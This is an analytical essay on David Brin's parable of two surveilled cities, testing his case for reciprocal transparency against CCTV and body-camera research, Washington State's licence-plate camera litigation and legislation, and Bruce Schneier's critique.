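# David Brin's parable of the two cities and the case for two-way surveillance

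## The story of the two cities

*The Transparent Society* (1998) is a book about surveillance, privacy and political freedom by David Brin, an American science-fiction novelist with a doctorate in physics. Brin argues that cheap cameras and databases threaten freedom mainly when a few people control them, and that the remedy is to let everyone use them, especially to watch the powerful. He opens with a parable about two cities of the near future that have cameras on every street. Only the police can see the pictures in one city, while every citizen can see them in the other. The parable has since become a reference point in arguments about how far a society may watch its members, including recent arguments about watching everyone to prevent a catastrophe.

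Brin first published the parable in a December 1996 article for *Wired*. By 9 December he had objected, in a mailing-list post titled *Re: Brin on Privacy* (1996), to a critic's charge that he thought privacy was evil. The article grew into the first chapter of the book, which Perseus Press, formerly Addison-Wesley, published in May 1998. In *Transparent Privacy*, Peterson (2004) used a shortened version of the story to introduce an interview with Brin.

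### The parable

Brin's opening chapter, *The Challenge of an Open Society*, sets the two cities "ten or twenty years" in the future. They look much alike, with dazzling electronics, the usual urban decay and perhaps slightly cleaner air, and people in both still worry about the next international crisis. Street crime has nearly vanished from both because tiny cameras on every lamp post, rooftop and street sign pan left and right, taking in everything in open view.

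In the first city (City One), the cameras send their pictures to "Police Central". Officers there use image-processing software to scan them for offences against public order, "or perhaps against an established way of thought". People walk the streets knowing that agents of "some mysterious bureau" may note any word or deed.

In City Two, anyone can use a wristwatch television to view any camera in town. A woman out at night checks that nobody is lurking round the next corner. A young man late for dinner looks to see whether his date is still waiting by the fountain, and a parent finds out which way a child has wandered. Near the mall, a police officer arrests a teenage shoplifter carefully and with attention to the suspect's rights, because she knows that many strangers are watching. City Two bans cameras from some indoor places but allows them in police headquarters, where any citizen can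 watch the bookings, the arraignments and the camera control room, to make sure that the staff there look only for violent crime.

Brin grants that a reader may find both cities chilling. He then asks whether anyone could doubt which one to live in if these were the only choices, and claims that they are.

### Four words

Brin does not formally define his main terms, so their meaning has to be inferred from how he uses them. He uses *surveillance* for any watching or tracking of people by technical means, whoever does it. This includes police cameras, microphones that locate gunfire, supermarket scanners that log purchases, the Swiss police tracing mobile phones, and a parent hiding a lens in a toaster to check on the babysitter.

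*Privacy* is harder to define, and Brin remarks that even legal scholars cannot agree on what it means. The privacy he refuses to give up is fairly narrow: that "of home, hearth, and the intimacy that one shares with just a few". He thinks privacy outdoors was always an illusion. *Anonymity* means going unidentified while in plain view or while acting on other people, as a face in a crowd or behind a pseudonym online. Brin has much less sympathy for it, and calls the right to act against others anonymously a fictitious one that shelters predators. Speaking to Stentz in *Unmasked Society* in early 1997, he blamed anonymity for much of the cruelty and loneliness of city life, though he admitted to enjoying his own.

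*Accountability*, the book's most important term, means being open to observation, criticism and penalty for what one does, especially when one holds power. Brin argues that criticism is the only cure for mistakes that people have ever found. Leaders hate hearing it, so he thinks a society does well to the extent that it can make them hear it anyway. He ranks accountability above privacy because he considers it essential to liberty, whereas he sees privacy as a desirable product of liberty.

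Brin's definition of privacy shapes the comparison from the start. The main thing people lose in City Two is anonymity in the street, which Brin values least. If privacy included a fair chance of crossing town without anyone being able to reconstruct the trip, City Two would have abolished a good part of it.

### What differs between the cities

Philosophers often use pairs of imagined cases like this one. They change a single factor, hold everything else fixed, and attribute any change in their judgement to that factor. Brin uses his cities similarly. He writes that their very different ways of life "resulted from just one decision", namely whether ordinary people would share access to the cameras.

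The two cities differ in much more than that, though. City One has a mysterious bureau, a hint of thought policing, and officials who lie to the public about where the cameras are. By the time Brin turns to City Two, he is calling the people behind City One's cameras "the secret police". At first only the police see the pictures, but some pages later big business and "certain well-heeled criminals" can see them too. In City Two, homes are "sacrosanct", rules keep cameras out of some rooms, and citizens have the same rights as any billionaire or chief of police. The police are "efficient, respectful, and above all accountable". People know that anyone can watch them through a camera on a lamp post, and they don't much care.

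Brin could defend some of this as the effect of open access. In his story, the officer makes the arrest carefully because she knows that people are watching, though whether real officers respond that way is a disputed empirical question. But keeping cameras out of bedrooms takes a law and someone to enforce it, not a wristwatch viewer, and City One could have the same law. Open access also doesn't make people relaxed about being watched by their neighbours. Brin wrote that tolerance into City Two. Beth Givens, who directed the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, an advocacy group in San Diego, raised this objection with Stentz before the book came out, saying that two-way watching "assumes a society much more tolerant than the one in which we live".

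The comparison is better controlled if both cities have the same courts, the same protection for homes and the same reasonably decent police, and officials in both tell the truth about the cameras. City One then looks less like Orwell and more like an ordinary British town of the 1990s. Promoters of the British schemes defended them to a reporter for The Moscow Times' *The New, Long Lens of the Law* by saying that elected councils ran many of the systems and voters could throw the councils out if abuses came to light. City Two still has an advantage, because a suspicious citizen there can look into the control room on any evening, while the public in City One depends on insiders, courts or journalists to reveal abuses before it can vote on them. That advantage comes from access alone, and it matters, but it is much smaller than the gap between a police state and what Brin describes as a city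 "not of people but of birds".

Brin's account of City One also shifts. At first, its citizens know they are being watched. A few pages later, Joe and Jane Doe hardly think about the cameras and may even believe official statements that the authorities took them all down a year or two ago, when in fact the cameras only got smaller. The two passages can be read as a sequence, with visible cameras first and hidden ones later, but they describe different wrongs. People who know about the cameras may censor themselves, while those who don't know keep speaking freely but are wronged by the deception and by whatever the bureau later does with the recordings. City Two improves on both situations, but for different reasons, which the chapter doesn't separate.

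### What Brin concedes about City Two

Brin calls his allegory a possible "gross oversimplification" and says that the people of City Two will have "ten thousand decisions to make". He asks, for example, whether the city should bar convicted felons from the network, since someone could use the cameras to follow a stranger home. Anyone could also set a program to scan the crowds for a particular face. That would catch fugitives, but it might also end anonymity in public for good, unless people wore masks or ran their own programs "to alert the watched about the watchers". He also asks what will stop a peeping Tom or a police spy from steering a camera through an open window if cameras become as small as wasps and can fly.

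He leaves all of these questions open, but they are more serious than he makes them sound. Barring felons means that someone must keep a list of who may look, which is the kind of power City Two was supposed to eliminate. The question of alerts is harder. Brin puts the police on camera but doesn't say whether the woman checking the corner leaves any record of having looked. If she doesn't, then neither does a stalker, and residents can monitor the watchers at police headquarters but not the million private ones. Fixing that would require a record of every viewing, open to the person viewed, and this record would itself be a detailed file on each citizen's interests.

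Brin expects some residents to envy the simplicity of City One. He writes "I like privacy!" and says he would find it hard to get used to living in either city. But he thinks one of the two futures is coming anyway, and he recommends City Two as the better one.

### Do cameras make street crime vanish?

The one benefit both cities share is the near-disappearance of street crime, which Brin based on a real example from Britain. He writes that sixty remote-controlled cameras in King's Lynn, a market town in Norfolk, sent video directly to police headquarters, and crime in or near the watched zones fell to one seventieth of its former level.

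Brown (1995), a Home Office researcher, had already evaluated the scheme in *CCTV in Town Centres*, comparing recorded crime around nineteen car-park cameras with crime in the rest of the police division and the rest of the force area from 1991 to 1993. Thefts of vehicles near the cameras fell almost to zero, but vehicle crime there had been falling before the cameras went up. Burglary fell sharply while rising elsewhere. Criminal damage also fell, but began to rise again after 12 to 15 months. Brown noted more than once that all these counts were low. The police did not run the system, so the town that Brin took as the start of the trend was never quite City One. Council security staff watched the screens and could send a picture to a monitor at the police station, where officers could ask for a camera to be moved but could not move it themselves.

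King's Lynn was also an unlikely place for a large fall in street crime, because muggings had always been rare there, according to The Moscow Times. Barry Loftus, who directed the project, conceded that the trouble was "a fear of crime, rather than actual crime". Two local figures do come close to one seventieth, but neither concerns the streets. Hansard's *Industry Watch* records a government minister telling Parliament that police had recorded no crimes on the North Lynn industrial estate in the first year of a security scheme that began in March 1987. That scheme included cameras, but the firms had also replaced the perimeter fence and cleared away obstacles to the view. A former policeman recalled in the Great Yarmouth Mercury that cameras had cut crime in King's Lynn's car parks by 98 percent in a year. Ratios like these can change sharply when the numbers are small. If seventy thefts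 a year fall to one, a single further theft turns one seventieth into one thirty-fifth.

Much better evidence is available now than when Brin wrote. *CCTV surveillance for crime prevention* (Piza, Welsh and colleagues, 2019) pooled 76 studies from forty years that compared places with cameras to places without. Crime fell by 13 percent on average, according to the College of Policing's summary, *Closed-circuit television (CCTV)*. That reduction would leave 87 of every hundred offences, compared with one or two under Brin's ratio. The effect varied by setting, with crime falling by 37 percent in car parks and 12 percent in residential areas. In town and city centres, the setting most like Brin's streets with cameras on lamp posts, 33 studies together showed no statistically significant effect. Nor did 29 studies of violent crime.

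Reviewers disagree about how far to trust that average. The College of Policing calls the evidence very strong, while the International Initiative for Impact Evaluation, which catalogues such reviews, gives the review by Piza and colleagues a confidence level of "Low". Later work hasn't changed the estimate much. *The internationalisation of cctv surveillance* (2022) drew on a database of 162 evaluations and again found "significant yet modest reductions". In King's Lynn, the cameras have been running since 1987. The Borough Council of King's Lynn & West Norfolk's *CCTV Annual Report 2023-2024* lists between 155 and 234 crime incidents a month for its camera control room, which now covers more than the town.

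Brin could still prefer City Two, because the size of a benefit doesn't affect the choice between the cities if both enjoy it equally. But they may not. Cameras are supposed to deter crime partly by making offenders expect to be caught, and Brown advised police to publicise them for that reason. If City One persuaded ordinary residents that the cameras were gone, it would persuade muggers too, and would have to rely on arrests. Recordings alone may not lead to many. King's Lynn's operators went back through their tapes over 300 times in 32 months and directly identified a suspect in three cases. In City Two, everyone would know about the cameras, but the monitoring might be too weak. In the review, only schemes in which staff watched live and could respond cut crime significantly, and strollers looking for their dinner dates may not do the same. The size of the effect matters most to readers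 inclined to reject both cities, because a 13 percent fall in crime, concentrated in car parks, is a much weaker reason to install cameras at all.

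## Reciprocal transparency and the claim that cameras cannot be refused

Brin calls the principle behind City Two *reciprocal transparency*: whoever can watch others must be open to being watched by them. He never states it as a formal rule. His closest statement in the opening chapter describes transparency as the notion that everyone may benefit from "carefully increasing two-way information flows". An exact version would be that if one party can observe another, the second must be able to observe the first by means about as good. This would apply to a police force and a citizen, an employer and a clerk, or two neighbours.

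Put this way, the rule is conditional, and a city with no cameras satisfies it because nobody there is watching anybody through one. Reciprocal transparency therefore rules out City One but gives no reason to choose City Two over a city without cameras. To argue for City Two, Brin needs the separate claim that the cameras are coming anyway.

*Sousveillance*, from the French *sous* ("below"), is a narrower idea that Steve Mann, Jason Nolan and Barry Wellman set out in a 2003 article. It means citizens recording or observing those in authority, for instance by wearing a camera into a shop that films its customers. Someone who supports sousveillance can still want the police cameras taken down. On his website, in *David Brin's transparency page*, Brin calls sousveillance "the wellspring of freedom", but he dismisses "blinding the mighty" as a futile endeavour that has never worked.

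Freedom-of-information law gives people a right to request records that a public body holds. They have to wait and sometimes argue over exemptions, and the right seldom covers companies or rich individuals, whereas a resident of City Two can look without asking. Brin counts the American Freedom of Information Act among the successes of accountability, but he complains that some officials delay and cite national security or privacy to avoid complying.

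Brin also does not want to abolish privacy, at least at home. He calls the view that candour is always better than secrecy "an absurd overgeneralization", and he favours increasing openness gradually and evenly, so that no side gains an unfair advantage during the transition.

### The argument for City Two

Brin spreads his case over a long and discursive chapter, but it comes down to five premises:

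1. Cameras and databases will spread whatever the law says.
2. Privacy laws blind the weak and leave the powerful able to see.
3. So the only choice left is who may look.
4. If everyone may look, the public can hold the powerful to account.
5. Liberty rests on accountability, and privacy is a product of liberty.

Hence a society that wants liberty, and some privacy along with it, should choose City Two.

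The third premise is an interim conclusion from the first two, and Brin's statement that the two cities "appear to be our only options" depends on it. If it fails, the last two premises could still show that City Two is better than City One (supposing that being watched does restrain the powerful, which is separately disputed), but not that anyone should build either city.

Brin relies mostly on trends for the first premise. Britain already had over 300,000 cameras, the price of a disguised nanny camera had dropped from $2,500 to $399 by the end of 1997, and an American admiral expected soldiers to have a palm-sized spy drone within a few years. He supports the second with the novelist Robert Heinlein's prediction that privacy laws would mainly "make the bugs smaller". The rich, the police and a technically skilled elite would keep using them in secret.

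The second premise also counts against City Two. If the powerful will own hidden cameras whatever the law says, then a law that opens every camera to the public binds only the owners who admit to having one. A police force could put its lamp-post cameras on the public network and keep its wasp-sized ones off it. Brin needs a reason to think openness is easier to enforce than privacy, and the best one he offers is an analogy with a restaurant.

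### Staring in restaurants

Brin observes that people hate to be stared at while they eat, yet they dine and hold intimate conversations in crowded rooms. They don't wear masks, and no law makes the other customers wear blindfolds. He thinks diners refrain from staring partly out of good manners and partly because they would probably be caught, which is more embarrassing than having a stranger see you "with asparagus in your teeth".

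Suppose that regulators try to prevent staring by ordering every restaurant to put up a maze of paper screens. A peeper can poke a tiny hole in the paper and watch unseen for as long as he likes. The screens remove the risk of being caught that had deterred him, so there may be more staring than before. Brin concludes that accountability and privacy are not opposites, and that people may need accountability to have privacy.

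That seems right about restaurants, but the deterrent works because in a lit room you can usually see anyone who can see you. With street cameras, you often can't. The young man checking on his date by the fountain may be across town, and all she could see is a lens. He is hidden like the peeper behind the paper, which makes City Two, as Brin describes it, more like the restaurant *with* the screens.

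The analogy holds only if City Two also records who looked at whom. Brin quotes Kevin Kelly, then executive director of *Wired*, who answered the privacy question with "More knowledge about who's watching you", but Brin doesn't include such a record in the city.

### The licence-plate cameras of Washington State

Washington State became a rough, unplanned test of the first three premises in 2025 and 2026. Dozens of its towns and counties had installed automated licence-plate readers, mostly from Flock Safety. According to Gaitán's *WA cities reconsider Flock traffic cameras as judge rules their data is public*, each camera takes six to twelve time-stamped pictures of every passing vehicle, sometimes including the faces inside. Software indexes the pictures by details such as plate number, damage and decals, and police could search them for 30 days before Flock's system deleted them. Ordinary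 residents had no such search tool, so this was City One's arrangement, at least for cars.

In April 2025 Jose Rodriguez, a tattoo artist who works in Walla Walla, asked the town of Stanwood for every image its cameras had taken between 5 and 6 p.m. on 30 March. He sent requests to about 50 agencies, and about three dozen complied. The cameras made him feel "watched by a bunch of prison guards", and he did not admire City Two. He hoped to show the towns that owning cameras had hidden costs. Flock's chief legal officer told Gaitán that lawsuits over such records were about making money from "bogus" requests.

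Stanwood and its neighbour Sedro-Woolley, which had received a similar request, asked a court to rule that the images did not have to be released. They argued that a picture nobody had yet retrieved from Flock's servers was not a public record, and that if it was one, it was exempt on privacy grounds. The Herald's *Judge denies request to exempt Flock footage from Public Records Act* (2025) reports that Judge Elizabeth Neidzwski of Skagit County ruled against them on both points on 6 November 2025. She agreed that the images had "serious privacy implications". But the exemption the towns sought covers specific intelligence information, and the police had photographed everyone, without connection to any particular case, which is partly why anyone could request the pictures.

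A Pierce County judge ruled the opposite way in December, but in February 2026 Judge Joseph Wilson of Snohomish County ruled against the city of Everett, which had also refused Rodriguez. When Everett's side warned that a stalker could use the images to learn a target's routine, Wilson asked whether the city "gets to invade everybody's privacy, but nobody else can have access", according to The Herald's *Snohomish County judge rules Flock camera footage is public record*.

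The legislature settled the matter a few weeks later with the Driver Privacy Act (Washington State Legislature, *Engrossed Substitute Senate Bill 6002*, 2026). It passed the House by 84 votes to 10 and the Senate by 39 to 10, and took effect when the governor signed it on 30 March 2026. The Act exempts plate-reader data from public-records requests, except for research that identifies nobody. It makes no exception for drivers who want pictures of their own cars. Police may still search the data for stolen vehicles, missing people, wanted people and crimes that are gross misdemeanours or more serious, but they must usually delete it after 21 days. They may not use it for immigration enforcement or collect it around schools, places of worship, courts or food banks, and deliberate misuse is a gross misdemeanour.

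The litigation then mostly ended. Everett agreed in June to pay Rodriguez $25,000 to settle, and Stanwood and Sedro-Woolley asked the appeals court to dismiss their own appeal because of the new law, according to The Herald's *Everett settles Flock records case for $25K* (2026). It is less clear whether the exemption covers requests made before the Act. A lawyer at MRSC, a nonprofit that advises the state's local governments, argued in *Closing the Blinds* that it does. A Skagit County judge apparently disagreed and told the two towns to hand over the images anyway, according to a brief summary of Cascadia Daily News' *Sedro-Woolley, Stanwood still required to turn over Flock camera images*. Sedro-Woolley may be unable to comply, since Flock's system had already deleted the pictures.

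### Could the towns refuse?

Several local governments in Washington State switched off their cameras or cancelled plans for them. Stanwood switched off its 14 cameras in May 2025, after receiving a records request. Redmond and Lynnwood switched theirs off days before the November ruling, soon after University of Washington researchers reported that federal immigration agencies had searched the databases of at least 18 cities in the state, often without the local police knowing. The sheriff of Skamania County disabled six cameras because of the ruling, and Mountlake Terrace cancelled its contract before installing any.

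The towns' next steps help to separate their motives. Everett restarted its cameras within days of the Act, and Stanwood announced that it would do the same, so their main objection had been to public access. Lynnwood and Redmond didn't want the cameras whether or not the public could see the data. Lynnwood's council cancelled its contract in February even though the mayor had asked it to wait for the new law, according to The Herald's *Stanwood to reactivate Flock Safety cameras in light of new law* (2026). Redmond's council ended its contract in July, nearly four months after the Act had closed the data to the public. By November Flock had taken down all 24 cameras there, including three that belonged to a homeowners' association, according to KIRO 7's *Redmond removes all Flock license plate reader cameras, citing privacy concerns* (2026).

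This happened in more than one state. In August 2026 Florida's transport officials ordered local police to remove plate readers from state highways, citing privacy and reports of misuse, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *Flock cameras must be pulled from Florida state roads within 30 days* (2026).

Brin could fairly answer that the general trend is still his. Guzman (2026), in *Washington law enforcement expands Flock camera use amid concerns*, found more of the state's police agencies turning to the cameras that same month because they were short of officers, and Flock boasts of over 5,000 agencies as customers nationwide. Refusals don't always stick, either. The City of Cambridge (2025), in Massachusetts, removed its 16 plate readers in October 2025, only for Flock's technicians to put up two more in November, without the city's knowledge, on an old work order. (Flock told the city, which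 had those two removed as well and ended the contract.)

Brin's deeper answer, on his transparency page, is that nearly everyone who discusses surveillance imagines "great big, visible boxes on lamp posts", when cameras will shrink until they are smaller than mosquitoes. He complains that people who want to ban them never explain how. A council can refuse a camera it is asked to buy and install, but if it doesn't know about a camera, it can neither refuse it nor open it to the public. Invisible cameras are therefore as much of a problem for City Two as for a ban, and give no reason to prefer City Two. Both of Brin's cities actually have cameras on lamp posts, and towns have been able to turn down networks of that kind.

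So the first premise is a good forecast of what most places will do, but it doesn't hold as a claim about what they must do. Brin partly admits this later in the same chapter, when he notes that its first half implied that transparency is inevitable. On whether any one future is compellingly likely, he says, "Personally, I think the jury is still out." That is a sensible view, but it is inconsistent with "our only options." His argument then applies only as advice for towns that already have cameras, or that tried to keep them out and failed.

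### Do privacy laws blind only the weak?

The best recent evidence for Brin's second premise comes from Mountain View, California. In early 2026, police there discovered that Flock had turned on a "nationwide" setting without telling them, which gave federal agencies, including the Air Force, access to local license plate data in violation of state law. According to the Berkeley Police Accountability Board (2026), another hidden setting had allowed more than 250 California agencies to make about 600,000 unauthorized searches over more than a year. The state law was in force throughout but did not prevent any of these agencies from gaining access. Similarly, a 2019 Washington State law barred most state agencies from helping with immigration enforcement, but the Border Patrol still gained access to the plate databases.

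Yet the Driver Privacy Act did limit what some powerful people could see. KIRO 7's *Stanwood reactivates Flock cameras* reports that the sheriffs of Spokane and Pierce counties shut down their camera systems within weeks. Spokane's deputies risked criminal charges if they broke the new rules, and Pierce County's sheriff said he couldn't keep car-mounted cameras from recording near schools. Both sheriffs were furious, which suggests that the law had taken away something they valued.

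The difference seems to lie in detection. Nobody knew about the Mountain View searches for more than a year. Once the police chief found out, he shut down all 30 of the town's cameras, and the council ended the contract three weeks later. A privacy law is about as weak as Brin expects when nobody can check compliance, but it is stronger when it comes with penalties and a record of who looked. That record is itself a form of openness, so his premise supports auditing privacy laws as much as giving them up.

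Public access to camera data in Washington went much as Brin feared. For a few months after the Skagit ruling, residents could request the license-plate data that the government collected. InvestigateWest's *Washington scrambles to regulate license-plate cameras that could aid stalkers* reports that Jim Leighty, an activist in Spokane, asked the county for every sighting in early December of a vehicle that a private company used to move immigration detainees to Tacoma. He thought it only fair that citizens could ask the government for the sort of information it collected on them. After nearly a month, he received one sighting. The county had first notified the company, doing by hand what Brin imagined software would do. It also checked requesters' names against a list of people under protective orders, much as Brin wondered about barring felons from City Two's network.

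The Act ended requests like Leighty's. Its sponsor's draft would have cut the time police could keep most images from 30 days to three, but the final version allowed 21 and still gave the public no access. Officials said the closure would protect people from stalkers. The danger is real, since a violent ex-partner could have requested a month of sightings without giving a name. But the prominent stalking cases that InvestigateWest found all involved police officers, including a chief in Kansas who tracked his ex-girlfriend and her boyfriend over 200 times in five months. The comparison isn't quite fair to the officials, because police had had the cameras for years and the public had had access for only weeks, and a stalker who obtained images through an anonymous request might never be discovered.

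### Other answers to "who may look?"

Even if the cameras stay, Brin's third premise oversimplifies the choice. City Two gives residents two separate rights, to watch the street and to look into the control room where the police are watching it. Residents need mainly the view into the control room to hold officials to account, whereas a stalker needs only the view of the street.

Washington's Act closes the pictures to records requests but keeps the search logs open to them, with plate numbers partly redacted. Every agency must log who searched the system, when, for what purpose and through which cameras, and keep the log for two years. Agencies must also publish yearly reports that include the cameras' locations. Journalists have already used logs of this kind to reveal that Texas deputies searched cameras across the country, including Spokane County's, for a woman who had given herself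 an abortion. The logs' usefulness depends on what officers enter, however, and for more than a dozen searches in one month Spokane deputies gave no reason beyond the word "investigation".

A town could also point cameras only at officials, in police stations and on patrol, and leave the streets unwatched. This would not strictly be reciprocal transparency, because the public would see the police without the police seeing the public, but it would keep the part of City Two that Brin cares about most. He would object that the police will get their cameras anyway, which again relies on the first premise.

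People could instead have a right to the pictures of themselves. William Freeman asked the police in Boulder, Colorado, for the Flock images of his own vehicle, and they refused. On 18 November 2026 a Boulder County District Court judge declined to dismiss his challenge (*Order Denying Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*, 2026), but the court has yet to decide whether he should get the images. Such a right would let drivers find out how much the police hold on them without helping anyone follow somebody else's car, but they would learn very little about what the police do with everyone else's images.

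## Whether seeing the powerful restrains them

Brin's case for City Two assumes that the public can hold the powerful to account if everyone is allowed to look. Bruce Schneier, an American writer on cryptography and security, attacked that premise in *The Myth of the "Transparent Society"* (*Wired*, March 2008), arguing that mutual disclosure works only between people who are already roughly equal. If two equals tell each other their secrets, both lose some privacy and neither gains an advantage. But when a police officer stops you and demands identification, the officer can use your name to search databases, start a file on you or put you on a watch list. You can ask for the officer's name in return, but you can't do much with it. Similarly, when a doctor tells a patient to undress, it makes no sense for the patient to ask the doctor to undress first.

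Schneier suggests thinking of a person's existing power as an exponent that determines how much new information is worth to them. He gives no numbers, so the ones here are only illustrative. Suppose that an amount of information *I* is worth *I* to a citizen and *I*² to an officer, and that cameras raise *I* from 1 to 4 for anyone allowed to look.

| Who may look | Worth to the officer | Worth to the citizen | Officer's lead |
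|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (no cameras) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Police only (City One) | 16 | 1 | 15 |
| Everyone (City Two) | 16 | 4 | 12 |
| Citizens only | 1 | 4 | −3 |

Opening the cameras to the public cuts the officer's lead from 15 to 12, so Schneier's objection is not a reason to prefer City One. It instead favours having no cameras or letting only citizens use them. Opening the cameras also helps less as the cameras improve. If *I* is 10 instead of 4, the officer leads by 99 in City One and by 90 in City Two, so opening the cameras cuts the lead by about a tenth instead of a fifth.

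The image covers what each side gains by looking but omits what each side loses by being visible, which is the subject of Brin's theory. An officer whom the public can watch may not dare to use everything he learns from the cameras. Schneier allows for this elsewhere in the essay. He thinks forced openness in government narrows the gap in power and is generally good, while forcing openness on ordinary people widens the gap. He therefore wants cameras trained on the police and in offices where lawmakers meet lobbyists, and opposes programmes that watch everybody.

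### Brin's reply

Brin answered quickly enough that the Sunlight Foundation's *A Debate* (2008) summarised both sides on 13 March. Brin's *In Defense of a Transparent Society* first replaces "new data" with "secrets" in Schneier's sentence about the exponent. The result is just as plausible, and Brin finds it creepier, because powerful people also gain more from secrecy than weak people do. That is probably true, but it is an argument against secrecy for the powerful, which Schneier opposes too, and it doesn't show that everyone else should be visible.

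His better argument is that citizens can pool their power by joining associations such as the American Civil Liberties Union, whose dues pay for good lawyers and technicians. This raises what Brin calls their common "Schneier exponent". In the toy example, an association that raised its members' exponent from 1 to 2 would erase the officer's lead in City Two, at 16 against 16. It would achieve nothing in City One, where its members have no new information (1 squared is still 1). Associations therefore give City Two an advantage over City One, but not over a city without cameras, where the two sides were already level without them.

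Pooling can also go wrong. A reader, Robert Poole, commented on Brin's *deep insights on info age problems* (2013) that outsiders or ambitious members can take over an association and turn it away from the people who pay for it. Brin's general answer to capture is to set elites against one another, so that companies, civil servants, academics and campaigners all have reasons to expose each other's misconduct. He would also strengthen protection for whistle-blowers and offer "henchman's prizes" to underlings who reveal their bosses' schemes. He complains that Schneier never backed up the exponent with research, which is fair, though Brin's own evidence is a broad reading of three centuries of history.

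Brin's third reply concerns Schneier's wish to expose only the powerful to scrutiny. Somebody would have to decide who counts as a dangerous elite, and Brin expects elites to write the definition and exploit every exception. The Washington State legislature did the sort of thing he has in mind when it ended public access to plate-reader images but let police keep theirs. For officials, however, the definition isn't very hard to write, because a law can cover anyone on duty who has the power to arrest, much as freedom-of-information laws cover public bodies. Billionaires, lobbyists and companies are harder to define because their power doesn't come from public office. City Two, which has its own rules about rooms and felons, also faces this problem.

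The science-fiction writer Cory Doctorow made a related objection, calling Brin's book defeatist. He asked, in effect, how citizens too weak to stop their rulers from spying on them could force those rulers to accept being spied on. Brin (2010) replied, in a letter to the newsletter of the Libertarian Futurists Society, that nobody can enforce a privacy law against a government without first being able to see what the government is doing. His remedy therefore has to come before Doctorow's. That seems right, but it only supports letting the public watch the police control room, not the street.

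### What a recording needs in order to work

Schneier's own example of useful recording is the case of Erik Crespo, whom New York police arrested in 2005, when he was 17, over a shooting in a lift. A surveillance camera had filmed the shooting, and nobody doubted that he had done it. Crespo claimed that a detective, Christopher Perino, had discouraged him from asking for a lawyer and told him he wouldn't see a judge until he signed a confession. Perino swore that no questioning had taken place. But Crespo had secretly recorded the conversation on an MP3 player. After the defence produced the recording, prosecutors offered Crespo seven years instead of fifteen, which he accepted, and Perino was indicted for perjury.

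The surveillance in this case went one way, since Crespo, the suspect, recorded a detective and nobody else needed to see Crespo. Schneier concludes from the case that police should record every interrogation and that defendants should have a right to the recordings. Brin might still claim that the case supports him, and in his reply he says that Schneier has swerved into praising a transparent society.

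The recorder also didn't restrain Perino during the questioning, because he didn't know it was there. It had an effect only afterwards, and only because a defence lawyer used it, prosecutors took it seriously and someone was willing to charge a detective. Brin (2014) describes deterrence similarly in *Brave Citizenship beats a Scorched Earth Policy*. He thinks police are less inclined to beat people who could file a complaint backed by evidence, provided that others will believe the complaint and that discipline will follow. Cameras supply the evidence, but they don't ensure that anyone will believe the complaint or discipline the officer.

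### Body cameras

Police body cameras offer the most careful tests of whether recording changes conduct. Brin cites Rialto, California, where all 70 uniformed officers had to wear them. After the cameras arrived in February 2012, complaints fell by 88 percent and the use of force by 60 percent compared with the previous twelve months. But these figures come from one small force, and a comparison with the year before can't separate the effect of the cameras from that of everything else that changed.

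A much larger trial in Washington, DC, found no such effect. In *A randomized control trial evaluating the effects of police body-worn cameras*, Yokum, Ravishankar and Coppock worked with the city's police to randomly assign 1,189 officers to wear cameras and 1,035 to go without. They randomized separately within each of the seven police districts and several special units, and published their analysis plan before they had any results. The officers mostly kept to their assigned groups. Those with cameras uploaded about 665 videos a year each, compared with 14 for those without.

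Over the seven months after the cameras arrived in each district, officers who had them used force slightly more often, by an estimated 74 incidents per 1,000 officers a year. The standard error was 87, so the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 95 fewer to 245 more. Complaints also rose, but not by a statistically significant amount. None of the seven districts showed a significant effect on its own.

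Yokum and colleagues consider several explanations besides the cameras not working. Officers without cameras often answered calls alongside officers who had them, which could have blurred the difference between the groups. Residents' phones and closed-circuit cameras were also so common that another camera may have added nothing. To test this, the researchers analyzed nighttime separately, when fewer other cameras can see what happens. They again found no effect, although they hadn't planned that analysis in advance. If the phones do explain the result, the study compared officers whom the public was already filming with officers whom both the public and the department were filming. Brin could then be right that being watched restrains the powerful, but the extra cameras would still be a waste of money.

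Other studies don't firmly support the Rialto result. *Body‐worn cameras' effects on police officers and citizen behavior* (Lum, Koper and colleagues, 2020) combined 30 studies, of which 26 measured the use of force and 22 measured complaints, according to the College of Policing's *Body-worn cameras*. The review found no clear or consistent effect on most behaviour. Complaints tended to fall, but nobody knows whether officers behaved better or people reported less.

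In a newer review of police reforms of every kind, *Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis Findings*, Jefferys, Crubaugh and colleagues (2025) pooled 18 American studies, ten of them on body cameras and the rest mostly on training. Officers who went through a reform used force 11 percent less and drew 18 percent fewer complaints, but neither difference was statistically significant, and the type of reform made no detectable difference. The clearest reduction, of 31 percent, came from the two studies in which officers or departments had volunteered. With only two studies, the gap between volunteers and the rest could be chance, but it fits the suspicion that recording helps most where people already want to behave well.

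All of this tests City Two only in part, because the police own the cameras. Cain (2026), in *Do body cameras change police behaviour?*, notes that officers decide when to switch them on, and that their departments store the footage and control who sees it. Auditors in the Australian state of Victoria found that officers had failed to activate their cameras in nearly 18 percent of the incidents that required it. An officer in New South Wales destroyed two body cameras after using excessive force. Police there also cleared an officer despite having footage that appeared to show the officer assaulting a man named Brad Kellson. Police in City Two have no such control over what people see, since anyone can watch an arrest as it happens. We can't infer from a null result for cameras that police control what would happen if they lost that control.

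### Minneapolis, January 2026

A bystander's phone comes closer to City Two, because the officer being filmed can't switch it off and doesn't keep the footage. On 24 January 2026, federal immigration officers in Minneapolis shot and killed Alex Pretti, a 37-year-old intensive care nurse. At 11:31 that morning, about two and a half hours later, the Department of Homeland Security said that he had "approached" Border Patrol officers with a handgun and "violently resisted" when they tried to disarm him. It added that he seemed to have wanted to "massacre law enforcement".

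Several people had filmed the shooting. CBS News' *In Alex Pretti's killing, a sharp contrast* (2026) compared the official claims with the videos. Pretti was directing traffic until an officer knocked down a woman near him. He was holding a phone, and when he tried to help her up, officers sprayed him in the face and dragged him to the ground. One officer took a gun from Pretti's waist and ran off with it about a second before the first shot. Pretti did have a gun, as the department said, and a permit to carry it. But five other newsrooms whose analyses appear in FactCheck.org's *Video Analyses at Odds with DHS Statements on Minneapolis Shooting* (2026) likewise found no footage of him holding it or threatening anyone with it. Within days, the border agency's own review also contradicted the White House's version, according to OPB's *Internal review contradicts White House narrative of Pretti's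 death* (2026).

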